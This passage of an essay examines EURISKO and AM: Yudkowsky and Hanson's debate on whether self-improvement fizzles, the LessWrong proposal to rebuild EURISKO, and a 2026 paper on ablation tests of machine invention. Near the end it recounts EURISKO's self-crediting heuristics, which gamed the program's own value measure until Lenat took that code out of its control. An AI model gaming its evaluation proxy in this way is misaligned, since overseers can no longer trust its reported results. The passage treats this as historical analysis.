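But the gains from feedback can also shrink until improvement stops. In a post a few days earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on itself. If it becomes 20 percent faster and uses the time saved to find proportionally more improvements, its total gain goes from 20 percent to 24, then to 24.8, and never passes 25. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO followed this pattern. It improved some of its heuristics, these made a few more improvements, and then, he wrote, the process "flatlines". He thought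 EURISKO's changes were either blind or the product of simple rules, and that it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He expected self-improving systems either to stall like this or to improve explosively, because steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

That last step doesn't follow from feedback alone. If dy/dt were the square root of y, y would grow roughly as the square of time, which is neither a flat line nor an explosion. Yudkowsky grants that such equations can't really describe a self-improving AI. His main argument against a middle course comes from the evolution of brains and the growth of human knowledge, and he uses EURISKO only as an example of a fizzle.

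He is also a little generous to the program. He calls it world champion, though the tournaments were American. He describes it as moving from "investigate extreme cases" to investigating cases close to extremes, as if this were a general change in its reasoning, but Lenat presents the second rule as one about *Traveller* fleets. He also calls EURISKO a more closed cycle than anything before it, although its attempts to change its control structure had always failed. This last correction helps his explanation, since a program that can't improve its main loop has less to reinvest.

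Hanson (2008), in *I Heart Cyc*, complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's theory of what went wrong. As Hanson understood it, Lenat had learned from EURISKO that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, people should enter knowledge by hand, as in Lenat's Cyc project, until a program knows enough to learn by reading and asking questions. If that is right, a clever new design is less likely to let one project quickly outpace everyone else.

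Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He argued that if you replaced every English name in Cyc with a random symbol, it could do almost nothing, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if you replaced their every word with a random symbol, and that this would be a terrible test of what the person knew.

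Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that EURISKO had stalled but disagreed about what it lacked. Yudkowsky thought it needed better methods of thinking, which might arrive suddenly, while Hanson thought it needed a huge stock of knowledge, which people would have to build up slowly. Neither cites Ritchie and Hanna or Lenat and Brown. Yudkowsky's source on EURISKO is a 1984 article by the journalist George Johnson, and Hanson quotes a 1993 defence of Cyc that Lenat co-wrote.

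Lenat and Brown's theory fits poorly with Hanson's argument. They thought mutation of heuristics began to work when Lenat found a suitable representation, which is a point in favour of architecture. In 1983 Lenat called a good representation "even more necessary" than the discovery of new heuristics. He also credited the *Traveller* win partly to EURISKO's "absence of common sense knowledge", which left it with few preconceptions about fleet design. Hanson reports Lenat's later opinion correctly, but EURISKO's results are weak evidence for it.

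Yudkowsky's argument holds up better. Over about six years, the average piece of code in a heuristic's slots shrank from 60 lines to three, and Lenat did much of that redesign himself. If EURISKO's most important improvement came largely from its programmer, its own feedback loop was weak, as Yudkowsky thought.

Ritchie and Hanna never examined EURISKO, but their demand for a clear account of what a program did still matters here. If Lenat's weeding accounted for nearly all of EURISKO's results, Yudkowsky could still argue that access to its own rules is not enough to make a program take off. But he would lose his example of a system that improved itself for a while and then stopped, because EURISKO would hardly have improved itself at all.

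### The proposal to rebuild EURISKO

In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), the LessWrong user cousin_it proposed that the forum's programmers write an open version of the program. As far as cousin_it knew, nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or seriously tried to. cousin_it asked, "What if it was a gigantic case of Clever Hans?" Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, until a psychologist showed that it was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners.

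The comparison is a good one, and it doesn't imply fraud, since the horse's owner was sincere. Lenat's morning visits were an obvious way his own judgment could have entered the results. He was open about the visits, but that doesn't show how much they affected the results. One commenter went much further and called EURISKO a "mechanical Turk", after the chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Others thought two tournament wins made it unlikely that the program had done nothing. The wins show that the fleets were good, but a judge at the tournament could not have known whether Lenat or the program had designed them.

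The post links to Lenat and Brown's paper, which cousin_it found mystifying as a guide to how EURISKO worked, but doesn't mention Ritchie and Hanna. Cousin_it soon ran into the same problem they had. Another user put Lenat's three long articles on heuristics online, and after skimming them cousin_it still had no idea what the main loop would look like. This is slightly unfair to Lenat, who does outline the loop. EURISKO chose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic, and reviewed the results at each level. But it also chose or assembled a different procedure for running its heuristics depending on the task, the time available and even the user's patience. Anyone writing that part from the article would have to invent much of it.

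Yudkowsky opposed the project for a different reason. He said it led towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and not towards "Friendly AI", his term for AI that reliably does good. He was glad that Lenat hadn't published the code. He explained that a Friendly AI would have to modify itself precisely, which called for a precise theory of intelligence, whereas EURISKO's approach was to throw together whatever worked. He thought EURISKO was a first step on a path that "leads to shattered planets" if people followed it far enough, though he did not think the program itself was dangerous.

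This is consistent with his view that EURISKO had fizzled, because he didn't know how much better a program would have to be to avoid fizzling. But if EURISKO was another Clever Hans, rebuilding it wouldn't have led to much, and the secrecy he welcomed kept anyone from finding out. EURISKO's code has been public since 2023. Its release hasn't led to any disaster, though his worry was always about what people might build next.

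A commenter made what may be the best objection to treating EURISKO as a model of self-improvement. The commenter argued that EURISKO's changes to itself were fairly trivial ones that Lenat could have made by hand, and that its impressive results came from learning a game. Someone replied that EURISKO had applied what it learned to the new rules of 1982. That is true, but the game was still *Traveller*, and Lenat's record has few signs that EURISKO became better at learning in general, apart from small lessons like the one about AND and OR.

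### A lesson drawn in 2026

Yuan Cao and Haiqian Yang discuss both programs in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. They argue that AI systems still search within concepts and standards that people have given them, and they take AM as a warning about how easily an observer can see invention where there is none. They explain AM's success as Lenat and Brown did, except that they call its mutations "random". They do not discuss Ritchie and Hanna.

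Lenat's example of a typical change shows how inaccurate that word is. AM could generalize "set of sets" to "list of lists" by replacing Set with List in the definition. It did this without understanding the definition as a whole, but a list is more general than a set, and the task was to find a more general concept. "Blind" would be more accurate, but only for the changes AM made inside definitions, which Dietterich thought were very rare.

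There is also some evidence from EURISKO that random changes are not enough. Lenat reports that a simulation of animal evolution made almost no progress when mutation was random, but rapid progress when heuristics guided it. He gives no figures, and the result may not hold for arithmetic. But he did test what happened without the heuristics, which is roughly the kind of test Cao and Yang want.

They ask for a criterion based on ablation, or removing a part to see what it contributed, rather than on an observer's impression that something new has emerged. A new concept would meet their criterion if the system does worse without it, if it reduces the work needed to solve a whole family of problems, or if it lets the system solve new problems. EURISKO's "nearly extreme" heuristic would be a good candidate for this test. Someone could delete it, give the program the 1982 rules, and see how much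 longer it took to design an equally strong fleet.

Cao and Yang also use the self-crediting heuristics as a warning. A system that can't measure real value must rely on a proxy, and may learn to satisfy the proxy instead. They recommend checking the proxy against real outcomes whenever these become available. *Traveller* gave EURISKO a check of this kind, since a heuristic could not win a battle by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. But Cao and Yang also want future systems to extend their own standards of evaluation, and see EURISKO as an early attempt at this. Lenat, by contrast, responded to H59 by taking part of the program's code out of its control.
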